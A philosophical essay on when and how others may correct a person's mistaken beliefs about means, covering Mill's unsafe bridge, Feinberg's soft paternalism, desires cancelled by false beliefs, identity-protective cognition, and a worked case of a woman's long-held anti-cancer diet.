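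A few philosophers go further than Olson. *Unbelievable Errors* (Streumer 2017) defends an error theory about *all* normative judgements, including instrumental ones. If Streumer is right, it is false that the man should pour the drink away, even given that he wants gin. Streumer also argues that nobody can believe this theory, and that this makes it more likely to be true because it undermines objections to it. Olson calls an error theory about all reasons "an extreme view". But even on Streumer's theory, the bystander's statement "That's petrol" can still be true, because it is a claim about a liquid. If the man wants gin, he will probably put the glass down without needing a normative judgement.

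### Why take the means?

Olson's reduction may seem not to explain why the man should be guided by the fact that drinking from the glass would not get him what he wants. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, complains that most philosophers treat it as uncontroversial that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, yet don't say why. Korsgaard argues that empiricists in the tradition of Hume cannot explain how this requirement guides anyone, and that rationalists cannot explain how it motivates anyone. Korsgaard instead grounds the requirement in the person's autonomy. Wallace (2001), who calls this approach "extremely ambitious", describes it as the view that choosing something means accepting a principle about what counts as a reason, which commits the chooser to morality as well as to taking the necessary means.

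Korsgaard also concludes that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are required too. This threatens the idea that people who disagree about ends can still agree on correcting means. *Practical Nihilism* agrees that accepting requirements on means but not on ends is unstable, but points out that one could respond by accepting both or neither. Korsgaard accepts both, and assumes that nobody could accept that there are no practical requirements at all. If someone could, the argument is incomplete. Korsgaard (2025), in *How We Can Be Free*, has since argued that Kant was mistaken to think the moral law raised a problem about motivation that instrumental requirements did not.

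Others think there is less to explain. *Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives* argues that Korsgaard need not worry about why people should care about taking the means to their ends. Finlay argues in *Against All Reason?* that there is no general norm requiring people to take those means. Such a norm would have to be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow and could also violate. Finlay finds interpretations that meet one condition or the other, but none that meets both. For example, if having an end meant taking the means to it, nobody could break the rule. Finlay instead bases each particular requirement on the person's desires.

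The drinker does not violate any such norm, because he wants gin and is taking what he believes to be the means to it. He would violate it only if he learned about the petrol, still wanted nothing but gin, and drank anyway. The bystander can therefore tell him about the petrol without relying on the norm. But she needs something like it to say that he *ought* to change his mind, or to act for him on the assumption that he ought to.

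### Knowing better, and caring

She also needs to be right about what is in the glass. Petrol is easy to identify by its smell, but other factual beliefs are harder to check. Whether Sobel's high-school sweethearts would make each other miserable is largely a matter of fact, yet confident friends are often wrong about it. If they talk the woman out of a marriage that would have been happy, they have replaced a true belief with a false one.

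The bystander also needs a reason to care whether the man gets what he wants, and theories of welfare do not supply one by themselves. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguishes moral theories that take people into account by promoting something on their behalf from those that do so by respecting something about them. Either kind can support telling the man about the petrol. But suppose someone intends to poison a colleague and has picked up the sugar by mistake. He too has a false belief about a means. If he wants the colleague dead for its own sake, a desire theorist may have to admit that correcting the belief would benefit him in some way, but hardly anyone would conclude that a bystander should tell him.

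Correcting means is therefore the least disputed kind of correction only when others don't object to the end. With the gambler, the order may even reverse, since an objective-list theorist might sooner talk him out of gambling than give him directions to the casino. The claim holds up well for ordinary ends such as gin or getting over a cold. Correcting someone's means and changing their ends both require getting the facts right and having a reason to care, but changing their ends also requires knowing which ends are worth having. Olson thinks there is no such fact to know, and many desire theorists think it depends on the person whose ends they are.

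## Does a mistake justify interference, or only information?

A mistake about means does not by itself settle whether others may stop a person or should only tell him. Nobody may force a man off the bus because the museum he is travelling to is closed, but most people would knock a glass of petrol out of his hand if he were about to drink it by mistake. It also matters how much he stands to lose, how certain the danger is, and whether there is time to tell him. The hardest case is someone who is told the truth and does not believe it.

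### The unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines someone starting across a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, Mill thinks others should only warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether his motive for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception if the person is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

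A little arithmetic shows why certainty matters so much. Suppose that getting across is worth $V$ to the man, that falling would cost him $L$, and that the bridge will collapse with probability $p$. Crossing is worth it to him if

$$(1-p)\,V > p\,L$$

If the probability of collapse, $p$, is 0.1, crossing is worthwhile only if its value to the man, $V$, is more than a ninth of the loss from falling, $L$. Someone out for a stroll would turn back, but someone whose child is ill on the far side might go on. If $p$ is 0.99, $V$ must be more than 99 times $L$, and hardly anyone has a reason that strong to cross. So a bystander who is nearly certain of the collapse can predict what the man would prefer if he knew the risk, without knowing much about him. At lower probabilities, the prediction depends on $V$ and $L$, which the man knows better than anyone.

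Mill does not discuss a man who hears that the bridge is certain to collapse and thinks the speaker is lying.

### Arsenic for salt

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's remarks into a general position, *soft paternalism*. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints a 1971 essay, he argues that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows all the relevant facts and acts without pressure or compulsion. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and drink, excitement, immaturity and misinformation reduce it. If someone sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs, believing it is table salt, Feinberg calls the choice completely involuntary, because the person has chosen something other than what they meant to choose.

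Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, answers the objection that the diner meant to shake that particular jar by arguing that whether an act is voluntary depends on how much its description includes. The diner voluntarily shakes the jar but does not voluntarily poison the food, and nobody can prevent the poisoning without preventing the shaking. Feinberg thinks the description that mentions the poison is the one that matters, and asks why anyone would want a right to make such a mistake.

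A bystander with no time to speak cannot be sure that a diner putting arsenic on his eggs is making a mistake, since the diner may want to die. Feinberg relies on how people usually behave. People rarely put arsenic on their eggs by accident, but even more rarely on purpose, so the bystander may presume an accident until there is evidence against it. The interference should last only long enough to find out. Feinberg changed his mind about how to find out. In 1971, he would have required a man whom the police had stopped from chopping off his own hand to prove to a tribunal that he was calm and competent, although Feinberg wondered whether this asked too much of him. By 1986, Feinberg thought that requiring this proof would be a "dubious compliment" to the man's autonomy, and that the tribunal should look into the facts itself.

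If there is time to tell someone about a mistake, there is no case for starting with force. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defends the principle of the least restrictive alternative, which says that if society can achieve its purpose without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense. Dworkin does not count laws that only provide information as paternalistic. A law that makes lenders state the true rate of interest does not restrict borrowers' liberty, except perhaps the liberty to borrow without knowing the rate. For smokers who do not know what smoking does to them, Dworkin recommends education and warnings. An AI assistant usually has time to speak too, since it can mention a mistake before it acts on a request.

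If the man on the bridge believes the warning and goes on anyway, knowing the risk, a soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist may still stop him, at least sometimes, as Dworkin explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002).

### Means, ends and governments

Dworkin's encyclopedia entry also distinguishes *weak* from *strong* paternalism. A weak paternalist thinks others may interfere with the means people choose if those means are likely to defeat their ends. A strong paternalist thinks others may also interfere with ends that are mistaken or irrational. A weak paternalist would allow others to stop a man from jumping out of a window if he expects to float to the ground. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would allow it. Usage varies, however. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses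 Mill's bridge under that name, though most philosophers would now call Mill's position soft paternalism.

Soft and weak paternalists agree about the man who expects to float, but they can disagree about other cases. Suppose a driver knows the accident figures and cares more about safety than convenience, but still doesn't wear her seat belt. A weak paternalist may make her wear it because she is defeating her own end, but a soft paternalist may not if her choice is voluntary. If a drunk man suddenly decides to devote his life and savings to a stranger, a soft paternalist may make him wait until he is sober. A weak paternalist may not, because the man hasn't chosen the wrong means to his end.

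In *Government Paternalism* (2015), Le Grand and New apply a version of the weak view to the state. They argue that people often show "reasoning failure", an inability to achieve the ends they have set themselves, and that government may step in when the gain in well-being outweighs the loss of autonomy. They do not extend this *means paternalism* to ends, because evidence can show that people are pursuing something badly but not that they want the wrong thing. Acland (2018) objects that people can also reason badly about their ends, and that Le Grand and New have no good reason to stop at means. Le Grand (2020), in *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, discusses other worries, including that officials may fail as badly as the people they are trying to help.

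A false belief is not in itself a reasoning failure. The diner with the mislabelled jar reasons well from a false premise, and a correct label would be enough to save him. Le Grand and New's argument for doing more than providing information applies better to people who have the information and use it badly.

### The man who does not believe the warning

Feinberg describes several people who do not want to be hurt but disbelieve a true warning. A diner thinks that the person shouting about arsenic is joking. A pedestrian reads a warning sign on a bridge, hears a policeman repeat it, and calls it a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot. Mr. Roe asks a doctor for a drug, and when the doctor says that it will damage his health, he answers that it will not.

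Richard Arneson, who wrote *Mill versus Paternalism* partly to criticize Feinberg's 1971 essay, thought that others owe people who act on false beliefs only a warning. As Feinberg reports the argument, people have a right to make their own mistakes, and a mistake is their own if they had a fair chance to avoid it. If an unsafe bridge has a legible warning sign, there are no grounds for stopping anyone even briefly. Arneson also objected that Feinberg's test would allow too much interference. If every false belief about means made an act less than voluntary, people would lose their protection against interference whenever they were wrong, which is when they are most likely to need it.

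Feinberg concedes that the test needs qualifying, but he does not accept that a warning is always enough. The diner may be to blame for his stubbornness, but he has still not chosen to die. Letting him die in agony would be an excessive punishment and "an odd way of showing respect for his autonomy". Feinberg therefore holds that a choice can be involuntary even if it rests on an error that the person wilfully maintains against clear evidence, provided that those who interfere have nearly certain knowledge of the danger.

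Soft paternalists agree that people may take risks if they act knowingly, but they disagree about what that requires. Arneson thinks a fair opportunity to know is enough, while Feinberg thinks the person must actually grasp the danger. Feinberg's reading fits Mill's reason for seizing the man on the bridge, because someone who disbelieves the warning doesn't want to fall into the river any more than someone who never heard it. But in another version of the conversation with the doctor, Mr. Roe accepts that the drug is likely to harm him and says that the pleasure is worth it. In 1971, Feinberg was inclined to let him have the drug, unless the risk was so extreme as to suggest that he was not choosing voluntarily. The awkward result is that Mr. Roe may have the drug if he accepts the danger but not if he denies it. Anyone who knew the rule could get the drug by pretending to believe the doctor.

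Disbelief also comes in degrees, since the pedestrian may think there is a small chance that the policeman is right, or a fairly large one. Kalle Grill argues that because anti-paternalism protects only choices that are voluntary enough, it produces "peculiar jumps in justifiability" and neglects the liberty of people whose choices are not. On Feinberg's view, a slight change in how much the pedestrian trusts the policeman could decide whether the policeman may hold him by force or must let him go.

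Because Feinberg requires near certainty, the view does not apply to every disagreement. In his examples, an eccentric who straps iron wings to his arms has no right to jump off a tall building, since everyone else knows he will fall. Dr. Brink, who has spent ten years developing wings from a new plastic and has debated them with sceptical colleagues, may test them on himself, because nobody knows what will happen. Feinberg would also let Dr. Roe, a distinguished biochemist, take a drug that a government laboratory considers harmful if his own experiments show it is safe.

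But Feinberg changes two things when he moves from Mr. Roe to Dr. Roe. The patient now has a doctorate, and the danger is now uncertain. The uncertainty should be what matters. If nobody knows whether the drug is harmful, Mill's rule would have us warn an ordinary Mr. Roe too and leave the decision to him. Feinberg says that a layman who disagrees with a physician about a medical fact "may safely be presumed wrong". That presumption is probably right, but it falls short of the near certainty he requires elsewhere.

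Often the pedestrian doubts the speaker more than the facts, because he has only the word of a stranger who may be lying. The policeman can then point to the cracked beam or drop a heavy stone on the planks. Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative would require the policeman to try this before using force. If the man still goes forward and the policeman really does know that the bridge will collapse, Feinberg's answer seems better than Arneson's, because the man would lose some time and dignity if held back but would probably die if he went on. When the harm is small or doubtful, that comparison no longer favours force, and a warning is enough.

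Feinberg does not discuss one difference between Mr. Roe's case and the others. Mr. Roe's doctor only declines to help, whereas the policeman uses physical force. A doctor needs less certainty to refuse to prescribe a useless antibiotic for a cold than to take it by force from a patient who already has it.

According to *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005), Arneson later came to think that Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism fail, and he argued for criminalising some ways in which people harm themselves.

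### Is it disrespectful to correct a means?

In a 2000 article, Seana Shiffrin treated paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for someone else's. On this account, the policeman who grabs the pedestrian is still open to the charge of disrespect, even though they both want the pedestrian to get home alive. He has put his own judgement above the pedestrian's and acted on it, in a matter that was the pedestrian's to decide. Kantians, who hold that people must always respect one another's rational agency, often object similarly. Dworkin reports their view that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them merely as means to their own good.

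Daniel Groll puts the objection in terms of rights. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) attributes to him the view that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, and that hard paternalism always infringes it. The paper argues that Groll has identified the wrong right. Taken literally, the right Groll describes would also rule out a friend's unrequested warning given purely for someone's sake, which is surely too strict. Whether holding back the pedestrian counts as hard paternalism depends on whether his choice is voluntary, a point on which Feinberg and Arneson disagree.

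Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, replies that helping people reach their own ends respects them. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she approves of interference only when people are confused about the means to their ends and the interference reflects their actual values. The aim is for everyone to "end up where we want to be". The diner would presumably be grateful to whoever knocked the arsenic out of his hand, and it is hard to see why he should feel insulted.

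The reply is weaker when one of a person's aims is to decide for herself. A walker who wants to find her own way up a mountain does not want a guide to march her onto the right path, even though she wants to reach the top. Forcing her back from a dead end would defeat the more important of her aims, but forcing her back from a slope that is about to avalanche probably would not. The same comparison explains why nobody may drag the museum visitor off his bus, since being manhandled would be worse for him than losing an afternoon.

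People who reject help may also know something about their own aims that the helper does not. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes that supporters of nudges, which steer choices without removing options, think people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. Sunstein adds that very strong evidence might lead these supporters to back mandates and bans. *Paternalism at a Distance* argues that paternalism is not inherently disrespectful and suits a state better than a friend, partly because a state can treat all its citizens alike. A seat belt law applies to every driver, so it does not single anyone out as a fool the way a friend does by hiding someone's car keys.

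### Who has authority over what a person values?

Conly's defence works only if the helper knows what the person values, and people may describe their own values badly. In the 1972 essay, Dworkin discusses a man who knows the risks of driving without a seat belt but says that the nuisance of fastening it matters more to him. After a serious accident, he would admit that the nuisance was not so bad. So in one sense he, like the man who expects to float, would change his mind if he could appreciate the consequences. Dworkin still thinks that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

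In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) examines such cases and asks by what standard a person's values can be mistaken. The main example is Mr. R., a 42-year-old rider who was paralysed from the neck down in a fall and needs a ventilator to breathe. A few days after the accident, once his doctors have explained his prognosis, he asks them to disconnect the ventilator. He has *decision-making capacity*, the legal and clinical standard for deciding about his own treatment. But two years earlier, with such an accident in mind, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request, because he is not himself.

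The intern appeals to values that Mr. R. has long held, which Ben-Moshe calls *internal* paternalism. Overriding him because society or the doctor has different values would be *external* paternalism, as when a doctor ignores a religious refusal because most people think the religion false. An internal standard can come from the person's "true" self, meaning the values that are most deeply theirs, or from an "ideal" self who has thought their values through and made them consistent. Evidence for the true self usually comes from the past, while evidence for the ideal self lies mostly in the future, though inconsistencies may hint at it now. For instance, Mr. R. might ask to die at once and also say that he most wants to see his son married next year.

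Ben-Moshe also requires that the person could come to accept this standard by deliberating, without a blow on the head or a sudden conversion. A person who could do so keeps the final say about what they value, although they may not have exercised it yet. This test also limits how long the doctors may hold out. If Mr. R. still wants to die after talking his situation over for an extended period, they should accept that this may be what he really values. Ben-Moshe does not claim that the benefits of internal paternalism in medicine outweigh its risks, and warns that doctors may mistake their own values for the patient's true ones. Doctors who misjudge Mr. R. would keep him on a ventilator against his considered wishes.

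For Ben-Moshe, weak paternalism may be just the limiting case of internal paternalism, in which the person's present self is already the true one and only the means are wrong. But Ben-Moshe's test concerns values and is not meant for someone who rejects a treatment only because they are bad at statistics. Persistence also counts differently for values and factual beliefs. If Mr. R.'s wish survives months of reflection, that is evidence that it is his own, but the pedestrian's continued insistence that the bridge is sound is no evidence that it will hold.

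## How can one tell whether a preference is only a means?

The pedestrian wants to cross the bridge because he believes it will hold, while Mr. R.'s wish to die seems to come from what he values. Most wants are harder to classify. Someone who keeps to a strict diet, or wants to get even with a neighbour, may want this as a means, for its own sake, or both, and may not know how much each matters.

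The obvious test is to ask the person, "Would you still want this if the belief were false?" Suppose a man wants to cycle to work with a strength of 8 out of 10, partly because he believes that cycling is faster than the bus. He learns that the bus is faster, and the wish drops to 3. If $w$ is the strength of the wish, the part that depended on the belief is

$$w(\text{with the belief}) - w(\text{without it}) = 8 - 3 = 5$$

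The other 3 must come from something else, perhaps his enjoyment of the ride. He will keep cycling if being able to read on the bus is worth 2 to him, but he will switch if it is worth 4.

The numbers are rough because the subtraction assumes that strengths of desire add up, and people are not very consistent about how much they want things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who offered people two bets of almost equal expected value. They often chose one bet but were willing to pay more for the other.

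The remaining 3 points may not be intrinsic either, because the man may also believe that cycling is good for his heart. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett quotes a stricter test from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who defines a desire as intrinsic if it would persist when the person set aside every thought about the thing's consequences and any other thought that is not part of the concept of the thing. Few people could do this on request, but a helper can partly apply the test by asking what else the person hopes to gain.

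Even the stricter test only detects whether a want depends on beliefs, which is not quite the same as wanting something as a means. Some wants disappear with a belief even though the person never wanted the thing as a means, and others persist after the belief is gone even though the person does not value the thing for its own sake.

### Means that are part of the end

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward the end", not about the end itself. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that the phrase covers two relations. Something can be toward an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being all or part of it, as in realizer desires. Williams's example of deciding what would make for an entertaining evening illustrates the second relation. In a passage quoted in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, he calls such decisions "constitutive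 solutions".

Suppose a couple want to marry in a certain village church because they believe that the bride's grandparents married there. When they learn that the grandparents married in the next village, they lose interest in the church. According to the test, their whole preference depended on the belief. But they did not expect marrying there to bring about anything further, because it would itself have been a way of honouring her grandparents.

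The difference matters to anyone who wants to serve the person's aim instead of granting the request. A doctor can replace one painkiller with another that works equally well, and the patient loses nothing, but nobody can work out in the same way what should replace the church. The couple can learn from the facts only that marrying in the first church would not have the meaning they thought. They might then choose the church in the next village, use her grandmother's prayer book, or realise that they mostly liked the story.

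The title of Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) reverses Aristotle's remark. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai and Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, finding out which means will work is ordinary reasoning about causes and effects, not practical reasoning. That seems too strong, since a traveller choosing between two trains is surely deciding what to do. The view is more plausible for vague ends such as honouring one's grandparents. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, argues that it often helps to specify an end more concretely before trying to act on it. If someone learns that one of their beliefs is false while doing this, the correction may change how they understand the end as well as what they do about it.

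### Wants that lapse

Asking whether someone would still want something if their belief were false does not settle whether they want it only as a means. A woman who wants revenge on her neighbour because she wrongly thinks he poisoned her dog would presumably say she would not want him to suffer if he were innocent, yet she does not want his suffering as a means to anything.

"Desires" (*Mind*, 2008), by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, offers a way to describe her desire. They argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and its condition. The object of her desire is that the neighbour suffer, and the condition is that he poisoned the dog. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, gives gentler examples, such as a child's desire that Santa have a nice Christmas, or a wish for an ice cream later "if I still feel like it". If the condition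 fails, McDaniel and Bradley consider the desire *cancelled* rather than satisfied or frustrated. They compare it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition is not met. The post suggests that utilitarians should count a satisfied desire as good, a frustrated one as bad, and a cancelled one as neither.

*Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a later post on the same blog, argues that ordinary revenge has this conditional form. If so, the neighbour's innocence cancels the woman's desire for revenge, and desire theorists can explain, without first replacing her desires with better-informed ones, why hurting the neighbour would not give her what she wants.

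A cancelled desire also leaves less for a helper to do. A patient who learns that an antibiotic is useless against a cold still wants to get well, so the doctor can suggest something else. When the woman learns that her neighbour is innocent, she may have no remaining aim, and finding her another person to punish would not help her. But perhaps she wanted revenge on *whoever* poisoned the dog, and believed it was the neighbour. Then she is more like Fred, who asked for the wrong box, and her aim survives the correction. Her reaction to the news would help to show which it was. If she asks who really did it, she probably still wants revenge.

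Desires can seem conditional when they are not. *Desires with Presuppositions* discusses someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar, and suggests that this person really wants tea and sugar, so a lack of sugar frustrates the desire rather than cancelling it. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that a desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not causing, say, a billion deaths. The post replies that the deaths would outweigh the desire without cancelling it, since one would still be sorry about Bob, and Bradley agreed in a comment. To tell the cases apart, the post asks whether going without the thing would be bad in some respect from the person's own point of view. Someone correcting a belief could ask the same question, because a person who regrets giving up a mistaken plan has lost something, unlike a person whose desire has been cancelled.

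Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, doubts that the puzzle calls for a third state besides satisfied and frustrated. In one case, Tom wants David Bowie's "Heroes" played at Alice's funeral, but loses the desire when he learns that she hated Bowie. The song is then played anyway, by accident. Shaw thinks that what Tom wanted has come about, but that he no longer has a desire for it to satisfy. Shaw also distinguishes between a desire coming true and a desire ending in the normal way. Eating ends hunger in the normal way, whereas a pill that erased the hunger would end it without satisfying it.

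Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's joke against the idea that whatever ends a desire must be what the desire was for. If a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, the idea implies that he wanted the punch all along. Similarly, if correcting someone's false belief ends their desire, that does not show what they really wanted.

### Means that became ends

The test question can mean "Would you want this if you stopped believing it now?" or "Would you want this if you had never believed it?" Someone who took up running because they wrongly thought it would cure their allergies, and who now loves it, would answer yes to the first and no to the second, but only the first answer is about what they want now.

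John Stuart Mill addressed such cases in *Utilitarianism*. *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* quotes him as saying that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that everything else is desirable only as a means to it. But Mill noticed that people come to want money for its own sake, often more than they want anything it could buy, and that they can come to want virtue in the same way. He answered that such things stop being merely means to a person's happiness and become parts of it, which is Wiggins's second relation.

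Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made this a general principle of psychology. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He was opposing Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced adult motives back to a few basic instincts. A sailor first loves the sea because it earns him a living, and still longs for it when he is a rich banker. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life. A mother who did not want her child first looks after it for fear of the law and the neighbours, but becomes devoted to it even when it brings her only trouble.

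The stories are familiar, but they do not rule out that the sailor now gets something else from the sea, such as a break from the bank. Allport's experimental evidence supports only the weaker claim that behaviour can outlast its purpose. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full, and rats trained on a long path kept to it for a while even after learning a shorter one. It would be odd to conclude that the rats had come to value the detour. Allport's other examples include tics, phobias and an alcoholic's cravings, which most people would be glad to lose.

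A preference that survives the loss of a belief may have become an end, or it may only be a habit. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) suggests a test that might distinguish the two. On this account, something matters to a person if picturing it fully would please her. A runner probably enjoys the thought of tomorrow's run. A man who takes a useless supplement every morning may feel nothing at the thought of taking it for another ten years.

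Fehige admits that there are complications. A person may be thrilled by something only because it is a means to something else, and someone who has lived in a cosy flat for years may feel nothing at the thought of living there because she is used to it. One of Fehige's refinements is to ask whether the person, when calm and sober, would be happier picturing the thing than picturing its absence. This should help with the flat. To deal with things that thrill her only as means, she would also have to picture both after her false belief has been corrected, because otherwise the patient with a cold will be delighted at the thought of the antibiotic.

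### Ends that began with a mistake

Few people would try to talk the runner out of running. A harder case is the man in *Desires based on false beliefs* who came to hate Joe because he thought Joe had injured him, and who now wants Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent. The post concedes that this case is very strange. But like Murphy, it argues that desire theorists should not discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. If so, they must presumably accept that the man's desire gives him a reason to act.

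The post reaches the same conclusion even if the man would lose the desire on learning the truth. It gives the example of someone with a brain implant that would make her want to eat grass if she ever learned some new fact about plant biology. Her present eating habits depend, in a sense, on her ignorance, but this has no bearing on what she should eat now.

Brandt disagreed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing intrinsic desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible. He considered a desire irrational if it would not survive this, and rational otherwise. The procedure may use only facts and logic. Sennett reports that Brandt excluded someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because they could bring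 in other people's values.

The implant case is a good objection to the idea that *any* dependence on information matters. It is less convincing against Brandt, who required the information to be relevant. Facts about plant biology have nothing to do with why the woman would want grass, while Joe's innocence undermines the man's reason for hating him.

Brandt's own test has worse problems. Some desires learned firmly in early childhood resist any amount of information, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater or an alcoholic who knows the dangers would then be rational too, and suggests classing desires that information does not affect as neither rational nor irrational. The test may also condemn too much, since repeated reflection on how one came to like Christmas carols, or even to love one's mother, might conceivably weaken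 the feeling. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reflection *would actually* diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* replies that this is no real distinction, because what reflection would do is still hypothetical. That seems too quick, because a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that merely might, even if neither is ever dropped. But it is often impossible to know what months of vivid reflection would do to someone's love of carols.

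Brandt's restrictions still usefully describe how to inform someone honestly. If someone tells the man that Joe is innocent, without pressure or moralising, any change in what he wants comes from learning that fact. If he still wants Joe to suffer, there is no mistake about Joe left to correct. One can then tell him that innocent people do not deserve to suffer, but this is an argument about his ends.

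### Beliefs that mark membership

People can have a stake in a factual belief itself, as well as in what it leads them to want. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term *identity-protective cognition* for the tendency to accept or reject factual claims based on whether they fit the outlook of one's group.

In the best-known experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct comparison is between the 75% of users who improved and the 84% of non-users who did, but comparing only 223 with 107 can wrongly suggest that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers as results from cities that had or had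 not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, where crime had gone down or up. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured the cream or the ban for some participants and not for others.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun problem they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer agreed with their political outlook than when it did not. The gap was 25 points for people who were less good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to protect the beliefs of their group.

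In later work, the claim that group identity affects how people treat facts has held up better than the claim that clever people are more prone to this. A person who already believes that gun bans increase crime has some reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever group they belong to. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2021) ran three studies that controlled for such prior beliefs. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the studies found no evidence that it did so more in people with greater cognitive ability. Greater ability instead seemed to strengthen the influence of prior beliefs. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Some stated beliefs are probably just expressions of support for one's side.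 When John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for answering factual questions correctly or admitting that they did not know, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply.

Kahan's explanation of *why* people reason this way does not depend on the second claim. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but expressing the wrong opinion can cost them friends, customers or standing at church. For that person, a false belief may be harmless as a prediction and valuable as a sign of loyalty. Survey answers about evolution suggest that people can keep these uses apart. In a 2012 American survey, 48% of respondents agreed that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the question began with "according to the theory of evolution", 72% agreed. Many respondents evidently knew what biologists think but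 would not say it as their own view. (Whether religious beliefs are factual beliefs at all is a separate dispute.)

If a person values belonging to a group for its own sake, correcting a false belief that the group shares can harm her in a way that correcting a belief about antibiotics does not. Suppose the belief leads her to waste money on a remedy, and she rates that loss at 1 and the loss of her place in the group at 6. Considering only these two losses, giving up the belief leaves her worse off if it carries more than a one-in-six chance of losing her place. If the belief leads her to refuse treatment for a serious illness, keeping it does her much more harm, and she is usually better off giving it up. The chance of losing her place depends on the group, since many groups tolerate members who privately doubt what the rest believe.

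The calculation does not justify deceiving her, because she may also want to know the truth, and the risk to her friendships is hers to judge. But it shows why it is less safe to assume that she would want to know than it was in the petrol case. The test question may also fail, because she may find it disloyal even to suppose the belief is false.

### A diet with a history

Suppose Ruth gave up meat, bread and cheese twelve years ago, after her sister developed cancer. She had read that these foods make the blood acidic and that acidic blood causes cancer. In fact, the lungs and kidneys keep blood acidity within a narrow range whatever a person eats. Food can change the acidity of urine, which her bathroom test strips measure.

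The diet has since become part of Ruth's life. She and her children cook Sunday lunch from her sister's recipes, and she met most of her friends at a monthly supper club for people on the diet. Before her sister died, Ruth promised her that she would keep to the diet, because they both thought it would protect Ruth. She has also come to like the food. The table lists an invented strength for each part of her wish to stay on the diet.

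| What the diet gives her | Strength now | Strength if she learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cancer, as she believes | 4 | 0 |
| Sunday lunch with her children | 2 | 2 |
| Her place in the supper club | 2 | 0 to 2, depending on her friends |
| Keeping her promise | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Food she likes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 3 to 6 |

The hope of protection is plainly instrumental, and it disappears with the belief. Sunday lunch is part of her family life, not a means to it, so another recipe would not continue the tradition unless she and her children came to see it that way. The promise may be conditional. If the sisters meant "keep to it because it will protect you", it lapses once the belief proves false, but if Ruth also meant it as an act of loyalty, it still stands. At the supper club, the belief is a sign of membership, and she may lose her place if she announces that the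 theory is wrong. Her liking for the food began with a mistaken belief but no longer depends on it. She could check whether it is more than habit by picturing the next ten years with and without the food.

Suppose Ruth misses bread and cheese with a strength of 4. Learning the truth then doesn't settle her preference, since 4 lies between 3 and 6. Even a friend who knows all about blood chemistry cannot say whether she would stay on the diet once informed. That depends on what the promise meant and how the supper club would react, and Ruth knows more about both than the friend does.

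Ruth's friend can tell her that the diet does not change her blood, and should add that eating plenty of vegetables is good for her for other reasons. If Ruth has been skipping cancer screening because she thinks the diet protects her, that belief is the most urgent thing to correct, and she can go for screening without changing what she eats. Correcting it is also urgent if she tells people at the supper club that they don't need screening, since the mistake then endangers them too.

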